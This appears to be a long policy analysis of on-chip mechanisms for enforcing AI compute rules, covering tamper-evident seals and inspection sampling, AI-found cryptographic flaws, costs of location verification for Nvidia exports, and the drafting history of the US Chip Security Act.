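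This standard is much easier to meet, because a serious violation needs many altered chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and wants to use some of them secretly for a prohibited training run of 10^26 operations that finishes within a year. It would need about 8,000 unlocked chips, or 8 per cent of its stock. Inspectors who examined 60 chips at random would have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one unlocked chip, because 1 − 0.92⁶⁰ is about 0.99.

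The seals don't have to be perfect either. People can apparently break some Cold War seals without leaving a trace, according to Petrie and Aarne. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, they would still have a 91 per cent chance of catching the company. A state with a million chips would be harder to catch, since 8,000 altered chips would be only 0.8 per cent of its stock. Sixty checks that never missed an altered chip would catch the state only 38 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need about 600 for a 99 per cent chance.

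An owner would try to keep the altered chips out of the sample, perhaps by reporting them as lost or broken. Hardware fails often enough to make a few such reports believable. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused more than three-quarters of the unexpected ones. Inspectors could require owners to hand over broken chips, and treat a large number of missing chips as a violation in itself.

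Inspections may also come too late. All 100,000 chips together could complete the run in about a month, so inspectors who came every three months might find broken seals and a finished model. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could send frequent signals that all is well, and that someone should investigate when a signal is missing. Inspectors might then arrive before the run finished.

The approach works only if the owner has to admit inspectors and fears the consequences of being caught. It does nothing about smuggled chips, and the prospect of leaving a broken seal will not deter a government that openly abandons a treaty.

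An owner who uses a software flaw also goes undetected, because the seal stays intact. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company might look for, or buy, information about firmware flaws that would let it deny having cheated. Ansari's reply is therefore convincing about physical alteration, which was already the expensive way to cheat, but it doesn't solve the problem of reusable flaws. Inspectors would need some other sign of those, such as a data centre using more electricity than its declared work requires.

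### Finding flaws with AI

Reusable flaws have become easier to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) says that its model Claude Mythos Preview had already found and exploited vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company's researchers tried, including several widely used encryption libraries. Those vulnerabilities were programming mistakes, but the model has now also found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. One result weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other speeds up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

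*Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours and that each discovery cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a scheme that fell from 128 bits to 64 would take about 2^64 steps to break instead of 2^128.

These results don't break the locks on any existing chip. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) notes that the HAWK attack doesn't extend to the other signature schemes being considered as US standards. The AES attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs an impractical amount of data. But HAWK had survived years of expert review, and a chip designed now might have to enforce rules well into the 2030s. Ansari warns that if cryptographers abandon a method built into the hardware,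 owners would have to replace the hardware. A chip that could switch to a second signature scheme would be safer, as long as its designers also protected the switching mechanism.

Programming mistakes are a more immediate worry than the mathematics. The firmware that checks a licence is ordinary software written by one company's engineers, and few outsiders have examined it. Suppose AI cut the cost of finding a reusable flaw in it from the hypothetical $5 million to $100,000, which is what each of Anthropic's cryptographic discoveries cost. Flaws in chip firmware could be easier or harder to find than those were.

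| Chips the owner has | Cost per chip, $5 million flaw | Cost per chip, $100,000 flaw | Cost per chip, physical alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 2,400 | $2,083 | $42 | $3,000 |
| 100,000 | $50 | $1 | $3,000 |

The saving would matter little to the owner of 100,000 chips, because a $5 million search already came to only $50 per $30,000 chip. A smuggler with 100 chips would not have paid $5 million but might well pay $100,000. AI would therefore matter most to small attackers, who could afford a method that previously made sense only for large ones. It should reduce the cost of physical alteration by less, since that work still needs special equipment and chips to practise on.

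*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024, describes the most capable attack today as a state operation with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. It suggests that a comparable operation might use 100,000 AI systems once they match human experts. The paper singles out on-chip mechanisms as a concern because the hardware takes so long to replace, and says it is probably futile to try to design anything now that would withstand superintelligent AI.

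Designers can use the same AI systems, and they can start before anyone outside the company has the chip. They also have the full design and source code, which attackers usually lack. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how AI can help designers identify what needs protecting, anticipate threats, plan tests, and write the mathematical checks that engineers run before manufacture. Its case study examines one module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator. The paper suggests the methods are useful, but it is not evidence that a chip checked this way would resist a determined owner.

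Timing favours the attacker, because a chip designed in 2027 and checked with that year's AI may have to withstand attacks that use the AI of 2031. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against nation-state attackers, tells buyers to settle requirements such as attestation and tamper protection with chipmakers before a design is final. Developers who want to protect their models from spies therefore have a reason to ask for some of the hardware a regulator would need.

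Since designers can't correct the permanent parts of a chip, they should keep them small and put the rest in firmware. Small programs are also easier to verify formally, which means producing a computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares the Linux operating system, which has millions of lines of code and in which people found more than 1,000 security flaws in recent years, with programs that can keep the software on a machine separated using only tens of thousands of lines. The paper predicts that AI will make such proofs cheaper. A proof cannot rule out physical interference, and the specification may contain a mistake.

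AI probably helps defenders more than attackers when components are new and simple, but it likely helps attackers more with chips already in use, which have a lot of older firmware and parts that nobody can change.

### How much security each use needs

Petrie and Aarne propose treating a mechanism as secure enough if cheating would cost most owners more than it is worth to them in most circumstances. Whether a mechanism meets this test depends on who the owner is and what the mechanism does.

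A location check meant to deter smugglers needs a separate key in each chip, and each key must be expensive to copy. Further protection would add little, because a smuggler can disconnect the chip. Existing hardware may well be good enough for this, provided nobody finds a cheap way to copy keys in bulk.

A licence that switches off smuggled chips has to withstand the most capable attacker willing to sell a way around it. The smuggler may have no laboratory, but the final buyer might have one, or might know a company that sells a workaround. A firmware licence on today's chips would probably raise the price of smuggling for a while, but it could suddenly stop working once somebody found a reusable flaw. CNAS proposed early firmware licences on roughly these terms, as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion.

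A large AI company has much more skill than a smuggler but also much more to lose. Ansari expects companies to attack the software more than the hardware, and thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot could in principle stop such attacks. A company would also have to keep the tampering secret among a few trusted employees, because others might report it. That risk offers some protection but no guarantee, since Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the modifications that let the company's cars cheat in emissions tests.

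For this use, a regulator needs prompt fixes for flaws, tamper-evident seals, random inspections and safe ways for employees to report violations, but not a chip that nobody can open. Engineers still have to produce a convincing seal for a machine that runs hot and is often repaired, but the remaining work looks more like development than a search for a new principle.

The safeguards needed to bind a rival state depend on whether it is cheating secretly or has openly rejected the rule. A state cheating in secret might use hundreds of specialists and may have helped to design the chips. Tamper evidence could still be enough if inspectors can enter the data centres, take sample chips apart, and detect software attacks by some means outside the chip. The main technical weakness would be a backdoor that the inspectors failed to recognise.

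A state that openly withdrew from a treaty could assign thousands of experts to removing the locks. Before withdrawing, it could secretly build 1,000 of the workbenches imagined earlier, enough to alter 100,000 chips in about 33 days. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes enclosures meant to resist this kind of opponent. The designers are confident that some version of their system is feasible, but they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

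No public test shows that any enclosure could withstand an owner's effort to defeat it. For now, governments in a treaty could rely on the locks only to delay such an owner for an unknown length of time. That delay would be valuable if the other governments had a response ready.

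## What it would cost and who would pay

A rule built into AI chips would cost money in five ways. Engineers would have to design and test the mechanism. It might take up chip area, use power or slow the chip down. Somebody would have to run servers and send out inspectors. New products could arrive late, and customers could buy elsewhere. The best-known estimate covers mainly the servers, which are probably the cheapest item. Slower chips and lost customers could cost far more, but the estimates for those are much less reliable.

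### Location checks

Brass and Aarne estimated in a 2024 paper for IAPS that software location checks would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They expected the checks to need at most several dozen landmark servers. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, figures they called "extremely tentative".

At those prices, 40 landmarks would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, leaving between $100,000 and $700,000 of the million for everything else. That might pay for a few programmers, but not for people to keep a register of several million chips or visit data centres.

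In September 2026 CSET concluded that location checks could be introduced at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". One reason the cost is non-trivial is the size of the network. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary, reports that CSET's full study puts the number of landmarks at 39 to 500. AI Frontiers gives a figure close to the upper one, citing research that found fewer than 500 landmarks can give good accuracy worldwide. At Brass and Aarne's prices, the cost over three years would be at most $0.9 million for 39 landmarks and between $3.8 million and $11.3 million for 500.

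Even $11 million is very little for a worldwide enforcement system, so server costs can account for only part of the difference between the estimates. The rest comes from what each estimate includes. Brass and Aarne priced a network that could show a chip was outside China. CSET's proposal adds a central register, an outside operator and inspections, which all need staff. An operator with 100 staff costing $250,000 each would spend $25 million a year on them, more than twice what 500 landmarks would cost over three years.

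The cost of changing the chips depends on where the signing happens. According to the R Street Institute, CSET found that signing in ordinary software would be cheapest but least secure, while signing in new hardware would be the most secure but couldn't cover chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia. But some chips under export control lack the secure area that this method uses, so they would need a different solution.

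R Street also objects that attackers could flood the landmarks with traffic or use the new connection to gain access to the chips. The operator would have to pay for spare capacity and security whether or not the second danger is serious, because an overloaded network would make thousands of compliant chips appear unresponsive.

Inspections are the expensive part of location checking. IAPS's 2026 guide to near-term methods calls on-site visits "labor-intensive and costly" and suggests reserving them for high-risk exports. The cost of inspections depends more on the number of buildings than on the number of chips. If a visit costs $10,000, a thousand visits cost $10 million whether each site has 50 chips or 50,000.

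### Mechanisms that limit use

For mechanisms that limit what a chip can do, engineers have mostly estimated time, circuits or lost speed, and those estimates still need to be converted into money.

| Mechanism | Design and testing | Chip capacity given up | Running costs | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software location checks | A firmware update | Almost none | Under $1 million over several years for a small network; more with staff and inspectors | Little |
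| Firmware licences | Possible within a year on suitable chips | Probably very little | Unknown | Little on suitable chips |
| Off-switches built into the silicon | Unknown | About 0.5% of transistors | Unknown | A new chip design |
| Encryption of the fastest links | Unknown | About 3% of computing power | Unknown | Probably a new chip design |
| Meters that count operations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 18 months to 4 years |
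| FlexHEG | $10 million to $100 million for a working version | About 0.5% for the checking processor; enclosure unknown | Unknown | 1 to 4 years for design changes |

The largest cost in the table is the 3 per cent slowdown from encryption, a figure from Petrie and Aarne. A chip that does 3 per cent less work is worth roughly 3 per cent less to its buyer, or about $900 on a $30,000 chip. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, so a 3 per cent discount on all those sales would have cost it $3.2 billion in one quarter. Some customers already want encrypted links to protect their own models, though, so they would get something useful in return for the slowdown.

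Petrie's off-switches need half a per cent of a chip's transistors, and how much that costs depends on demand. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so a product that sells for $30,000 costs it about $7,500 to make, and half a per cent of that is less than $40. But if Nvidia can sell everything its suppliers can produce, using half a per cent of each chip for security leaves it with half a per cent less computing power to sell, and it loses about $150 per product.

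Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that in 2020 the German chipmaker Infineon calculated that adding location tracking to a $2 microcontroller, a small chip used in household appliances, would make it a $5 chip. Most of the reasons Infineon's Erik Wood gave concern manufacturing, because the company would have had to program and test the chips in secure rooms, at a higher rate and with minimum quantities. An extra $3 would be negligible on a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars, and leading AI chips already receive secret keys at the factory.

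A delay could cost more than any of this. Nvidia's data-centre sales come to about $36 billion a month. If a new chip were late, customers would go on buying the previous model, so the company would lose only part of that. If they would have paid a fifth more for the new one, each month of delay would cost Nvidia about $7 billion. The risk of delay depends partly on the deadline. With two or three years' notice from Congress, designers could add the mechanism to a chip they had not finished, whereas a six-month deadline could force them to reopen a design that was nearly ready.

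Licences have a running cost that location checks don't, because a mistake can stop lawful work. If a fault in the renewal system idled 100,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour, the owners would lose $7.2 million a day. A regulator could reduce the risk by renewing licences weeks before they expire, but smuggled chips could then run for longer.

There seems to be no public estimate of what the finished FlexHEG hardware would cost per chip. The top of Petrie and Aarne's range for development comes to $100 per chip when spread over a million chips, so development is unlikely to make the design too expensive. The enclosure could, partly because it hinders repairs. If operators had to discard an extra 1 per cent of their chips each year because the enclosure prevented repairs, the loss would average $300 a year for every $30,000 chip. Nobody will know whether 1 per cent is too high or too low until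 someone has run a fair number of sealed machines in a real data centre.

### The direct cost compared with lost sales

Suppose the United States required location checks on every data-centre chip that Nvidia exports, using a much more lavish system than Brass and Aarne had in mind. The staff numbers and prices below are invented, except for the landmark figures, which come from the top of Brass and Aarne's range.

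| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 500 landmarks, with set-up spread over three years | $4 million |
| 100 staff for the register and reports, at $250,000 | $25 million |
| 50 firmware engineers, at $400,000 | $20 million |
| 5,000 inspections, at $10,000 | $50 million |
| Total | About $100 million |

Let C be this yearly cost, R the yearly revenue from foreign sales, and m the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. The direct cost as a share of the price is C/R. If Nvidia lost a fraction x of its foreign sales, it would lose xmR in gross profit. The two are equal when

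x = C / (mR)

Nvidia's data-centre revenue is about $430 billion a year, based on its latest quarter multiplied by four. If we assume that foreign buyers account for 30 per cent of this, R is about $129 billion. At $30,000 each, that would be 4.3 million chips. The true number of chips is lower because the revenue includes networking and other equipment, but this doesn't affect the percentages.

The direct cost of the checks, including servers, staff, engineers and inspectors, is about $23 a chip, or 0.08 per cent of the price. At a margin of 74.8 per cent, the lost profit would match that cost if the checks drove away about one foreign sale in a thousand.

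Changing the foreign share doesn't make the direct costs significant. The break-even point is 0.2 per cent of foreign sales at a 15 per cent share and 0.06 per cent at a 50 per cent share. So it hardly matters to Nvidia whether the system costs $1 million or $100 million, when losing 10 per cent of foreign sales would reduce its gross profit by almost $10 billion a year.

The comparison is different for a mechanism that slows the chip. If encryption took 3 per cent of the computing power, and only exported chips had it, foreign sales would have to fall by about 4 per cent before the lost profit exceeded the cost of the slowdown. If Nvidia used one design for everybody, American customers would get slower chips too, and foreign sales would have to fall by about 13 per cent. For such mechanisms, the engineering cost is large enough to be an obstacle even if Nvidia loses no buyers.

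All these figures are based on the assumption that when a foreign buyer decides not to buy a chip, it goes unsold. If Nvidia could sell nine out of ten of those chips to somebody else at the same price, it would have to lose 1 per cent of its foreign customers, instead of 0.1 per cent, for the loss to match the cost of the location checks.

### Whether customers would leave

Nvidia treats tracking and fears of hidden access to its chips as one problem, according to Transformer. Either could lose the company the trust of overseas customers, and with it market share. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI.

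Sales would fall substantially only if foreign buyers had an alternative to monitored chips and disliked the monitoring enough to accept the alternative's drawbacks.

Some buyers surely dislike having rules enforced by their chips. A defence ministry would care more than a start-up that rents out chips, and either would object more to a remote off-switch than to a server check showing that the chip is somewhere near Singapore. But there seems to be no public estimate of how many would refuse to buy. Customers already run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence on more than 100,000 GPUs, so monitoring doesn't put everyone off, but most of those customers chose the tool themselves, and they control it.

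The claim about alternatives is much weaker, at least for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. An American law could cover all three companies, so buyers could not avoid it by switching among them. The remaining alternatives are Chinese suppliers, the largest of which is Huawei.

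Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each chip is less powerful. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, another Epoch AI analysis, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the two gaps and expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They predict that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict what it most needs to grow.

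In a second Epoch AI analysis, from November, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. The analysis compares two sites rather than two countries' industries, but Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China.

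Huawei also has few AI chips to spare for foreign buyers. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling them worldwide.

If Huawei makes 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and Nvidia sells 30 per cent of its output abroad, Huawei's entire production equals about 13 per cent of Nvidia's foreign sales. Huawei could replace that much only if it sold nothing in China. Foreign buyers therefore cannot switch from American chips in large numbers for now, whatever they think of monitoring.

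Even a small shift of customers to Huawei, however, could outweigh the direct costs. One-thousandth of Nvidia's foreign sales is less than 1 per cent of Huawei's output. If a few governments that particularly distrust Washington moved orders of that size to Huawei, and Nvidia couldn't resell the chips, its lost profit would exceed the $100 million. The supply figures rule out a collapse in exports, but not a loss larger than the cost of running the checks.

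Nvidia could probably resell the chips at the moment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says demand still exceeds supply. The American think tank IFP reports that the largest US cloud companies have growing backlogs of orders for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It estimates that making 100,000 of the older H200s for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell chips, because both use the same scarce memory. While the shortage lasts, losing a foreign customer would mostly mean that an American one gets its chips sooner.

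But shortages end, and Nvidia is spending as if it expects to sell far more chips. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. If demand then weakened, every lost customer would matter. The fear of lost sales makes most sense for the 2030s, when Huawei may have chips to export and some buyers may already have decided not to depend on American chips.

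According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter assumes no revenue from selling data-centre computing hardware to China, so losing those sales to American location checks would not lower the forecast. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Tracking might make approval less likely, but Beijing could still withhold it if the chips had no tracking.

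### Selling verified chips to more countries

Location checks could also win sales. Brass and Aarne argued that better ways to prevent smuggling could reduce the need for broad bans and countrywide licence requirements. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook also favours tying exports to verification. It argues that blanket restrictions have to cover every country suspected of helping smugglers, which hurts American firms in the short run and encourages foreign competitors in the long run. On this view, selling a monitored chip should be compared with making no sale, rather than with selling an unmonitored chip.

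The gain might come from exempting verified chips from export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. Location checks are good at detecting diversion. If these countries made up a tenth of Nvidia's foreign sales, and the licences cost the company a tenth of its business there, it would lose 1 per cent of its foreign sales, or almost $1 billion in gross profit a year. With an exemption for verified chips, Nvidia would get back ten times what the checks cost.

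The government would have to offer that bargain, though. The rule exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if they meet reporting requirements, but a Malaysian company can't qualify by proving where its chips are. A location check also wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres, which the rule also targets. Officials might reasonably keep requiring some licences for that reason alone.

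If a shortage means Nvidia can already sell every chip, permission to sell in a new market such as Malaysia brings in little extra money, just as losing a customer there costs little. Supporters of the checks who discount lost sales because of the shortage must therefore discount the gains from new markets too.

### Why a chipmaker might not volunteer

Suppose location checks cost Nvidia $100 million a year to run and $400 million in lost profit, and save it $50 million in legal trouble. Suppose they are also worth $2 billion a year to the public because they slow a military rival. The total benefits exceed the costs by more than $1.5 billion, but Nvidia loses $450 million, so it would be reasonable for the company to refuse the checks and for the government to insist on them. Economists call benefits to people outside a transaction positive externalities, and markets tend to supply too little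 of the things that produce them.

Chip smuggling makes the gap wider than in most such cases, because the chipmaker is paid for a smuggled chip when the first buyer purchases it. Tavenner cites an estimate that 450,000 chips were smuggled over two years. At $30,000 each and the current margin, they would have earned their makers about $5 billion a year in gross profit. Checks that stopped half of the trade would put $2.5 billion a year at risk, 25 times the direct cost in the example, though the makers could recover much of the loss by selling the chips to customers already waiting for them. Nvidia has played down smuggling, saying, according to Marketplace, that building big data centres from such chips is not technically or economically feasible.

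A company that acts alone also risks losing customers to its rivals. If only Nvidia's chips reported their location, a buyer who objected could turn to AMD or Google. A law covering every American chipmaker would remove the risk of losing customers to American rivals, so a firm that resisted going first might still accept one. But firms would still have reason to resist the law, because it would not cover their competitor Huawei and because they profit from chips that smugglers buy.

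According to Newsroom America, Illinois congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do what his bill required. He did not ask them why it wasn't already doing so. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. If he is right, the company was able to add the checks, and fear of losing sales could explain why it hadn't. But it may instead have doubted that the checks would catch many smugglers, or it may have been waiting to see what Congress would require.

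Nvidia has since taken a partial step by requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, as one would expect from a company with some private reasons to act. The requirement spares Nvidia awkward questions about its riskiest customers, and the company may hope to head off a stricter law. Nvidia has less reason to extend the requirement to buyers who would complain more, or to give an outsider control of the system.

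The direct costs would be easy to cover if a government decided who should pay. The Center for AI Safety emphasises that the Chip Security Act would require companies, not the government, to prove where their chips are. IAPS says BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor could carry out the checks, but no system for accrediting auditors exists yet. IAPS favours methods that need few extra government staff, because BIS is short of money. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole agency for fiscal year 2027. The $100 million system in the example would use 22 per cent of that, while Nvidia earns $100 million in revenue in about two hours.

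A fee of about $23 on each exported chip would raise the same amount without drawing on BIS's budget. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can presumably already charge the most that customers will pay, so the fee would come mostly out of its profits. In a more competitive market, buyers would bear more of it. Data-centre owners would also have the work of installing updates, answering queries about chips that don't respond and letting inspectors in.

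Compensating chipmakers for lost sales would be much harder. A government can check an invoice for 500 servers, but it can't observe the orders a foreign buyer would have placed if the chips had not reported their location. Buyers rarely explain their decisions to a foreign government, and a company that expected compensation would have a strong incentive to blame location reporting for sales it had lost because of price.

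## What United States law requires, and the fight over it

Congress would not have to compensate chipmakers for lost sales if it made verification a condition of exporting their chips, as the Chip Security Act would. On 9 December 2026 the Act had not yet become law. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The president would then have to sign the bill.

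Legislators like to attach other measures to the defence bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act, because it passes almost every year. The Chip Security Act took nineteen months to be attached to it and became weaker during that time.

### What exporters would have to do

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version of the bill in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip sold abroad. Any company with an export licence would have had to tell BIS promptly if it learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

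In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who sponsors the Act in the House, offered a longer version as an amendment to the defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers AI chips, and computers containing them, that are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors and chips that route network traffic. Companies such as TSMC that only make chips to other companies' designs would not have to secure the chips against diversion, though Commerce could require information from these manufacturers.

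Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally moved it to a prohibited destination, such as China. Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The June text lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chip is supposed to be
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
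- timed replies to a landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce believes can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone somewhere prohibited.

Commerce would decide which of these to accept, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. If it accepted audits or company statements everywhere, exporters could comply without changing any firmware. In these statements, which the bill calls attestations, a company vouches for its chips after proving to Commerce that it keeps continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal. No cryptography is involved. Accepting a company's word seems reasonable for an American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia, which has a lot to lose from lying, but would be useless for a smuggler's shell company. How well attestations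 work would therefore depend largely on which companies Commerce trusts.

The audits are also open to evasion because "periodic" visits need not be random, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. An owner who knows the date can prepare, perhaps by borrowing chips to replace those that have gone to China. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, because the June text doesn't prevent unannounced audits.

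The requirement would apply when a chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes hands within one. So a chip that reached Malaysia in 2025 and has stayed with the same owner seems exempt until the owner sells it. Commerce could still verify that chip's location itself, as the text allows for any covered chip that a company has exported.

### How the deadlines and duties changed

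Rehman quotes parts of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That version falls between the other two in date and mostly in strictness.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Extent of the requirement | Location verification on every covered export | Verification of diversion, as far as practicable | Verification of diversion, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
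| Reports to BIS about suspect chips | Required | Required | Optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| If Commerce finds a stronger mechanism appropriate | It must require it | It may require it | It may require it |

Suppose the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026. Under the 2025 version, companies would have had to verify locations by the end of June 2027, and any stronger mechanisms would have become compulsory by the end of 2029. Under the June 2026 text, those deadlines would be the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, and Commerce could decide against stronger mechanisms. Commerce could also act before the deadlines, and Rehman wants campaigners to demand that it does.

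The additional six months are mostly for officials. Under the June text, Commerce would report to Congress after 210 days on which mechanisms it favoured, propose regulations by day 270 and issue final ones by day 365. Engineers would get little time after the final rule, but they might not need much. The text can't be read as requiring physical changes to a chip for location verification, and in all three versions the first requirement is limited to techniques that are already feasible when the Act becomes law. This partly answers the industry association's complaint that the mandates may be infeasible. If pings didn't work, Commerce could use audits instead.

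The change in reporting matters more than the delay. The 2025 bill required a company to report only if it obtained "credible information" that something was wrong with a chip. A chip that stopped responding might not have counted, because the company could always say it had assumed a fault. Under the committee's much better test, companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. Smugglers will usually disconnect their chips, so a lack of response is the evidence officials most need. The June text keeps the committee's test but says only that the final rule "may include" it.

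An administration that disliked the Act could comply with it while doing very little, because the Act would require only the mechanisms that Commerce recommended. The administration could also waive any part of the Act by finding, among other things, that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and that its other powers had not dealt with competing foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before the waiver. Such an analysis would be hard to write honestly as long as Huawei has few chips to export, but it may be easier in the 2030s.

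Campaigners also could not easily sue if Commerce missed its deadlines. Under the June text, the Act would fall under a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. Congress itself would have to put pressure on Commerce, through hearings and budgets.

### Tracking without a kill switch

The 2025 bill's study of stronger mechanisms was to cover ways to verify a chip's workload and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The obvious modification is to disable them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* treated this part of the study as a step toward a kill switch, and argued that even the tracking would give attackers new ways in.

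Supporters responded by changing the bill. A House redraft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), added a clause under which the Act may not be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The June 2026 text keeps this clause and drops workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the list of things to study, though Commerce could still study any other method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

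If the final bill keeps this clause, Congress will require companies to track where chips are, but not to limit what the chips can do. The law would not require offline licences, off-switches, limits on links or FlexHEG, so their designers would have no legal deadline. Negotiators had from June to December to change the wording, so the final version may differ.

The clause is weaker than some supporters suggest. It says what the Act does not direct Commerce to do, but it does not prohibit Commerce from doing it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics, nonetheless claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law intact. BIS used those powers in 2023 when it asked for ideas about chips that could limit the training of dangerous models, and it could presumably still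 offer easier licensing to a company that volunteered such a chip. Officials who tried to make such a chip compulsory would have to explain why they were requiring something that Congress had expressly declined to ask for.

Under the July 2025 draft, the Act could not be read as requiring anything that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. Opponents could have used that phrase against every ping system, because almost any new connection adds some risk. The June 2026 text changed the phrase to "meaningfully undermine", which could allow a connection whose risks are small.

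### How the Act reached the defence bill

A different chip measure came close to becoming law a year earlier. In September 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed requiring American makers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American firms before selling them to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). This was the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. The Senate included the measure in its version of the fiscal year 2026 defence bill, which it passed 77 to 20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against the measure with the White House's support, The Business Times reports, and the final bill left it out.

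The GAIN AI Act needed no new technology, because a company can check its order book to see whether American customers are still waiting for chips. Its defeat was therefore political, and opponents most likely objected because it threatened sales in China. Huizenga also drafted chip security rules as an August 2025 amendment to the same defence bill, and those did not become law either.

The Chip Security Act threatens sales less directly because it bans none, and it met much less resistance in committee. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on 26 March 2026 as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described it on the day as a voice vote. The week before, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server manufacturer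 Super Micro Computer, alleging that he had diverted Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, presented the bill as a way to keep exported chips from the Chinese military. He was arguing for export enforcement, and a unanimous vote for it is weak evidence of how the same members would vote on a limit on training.

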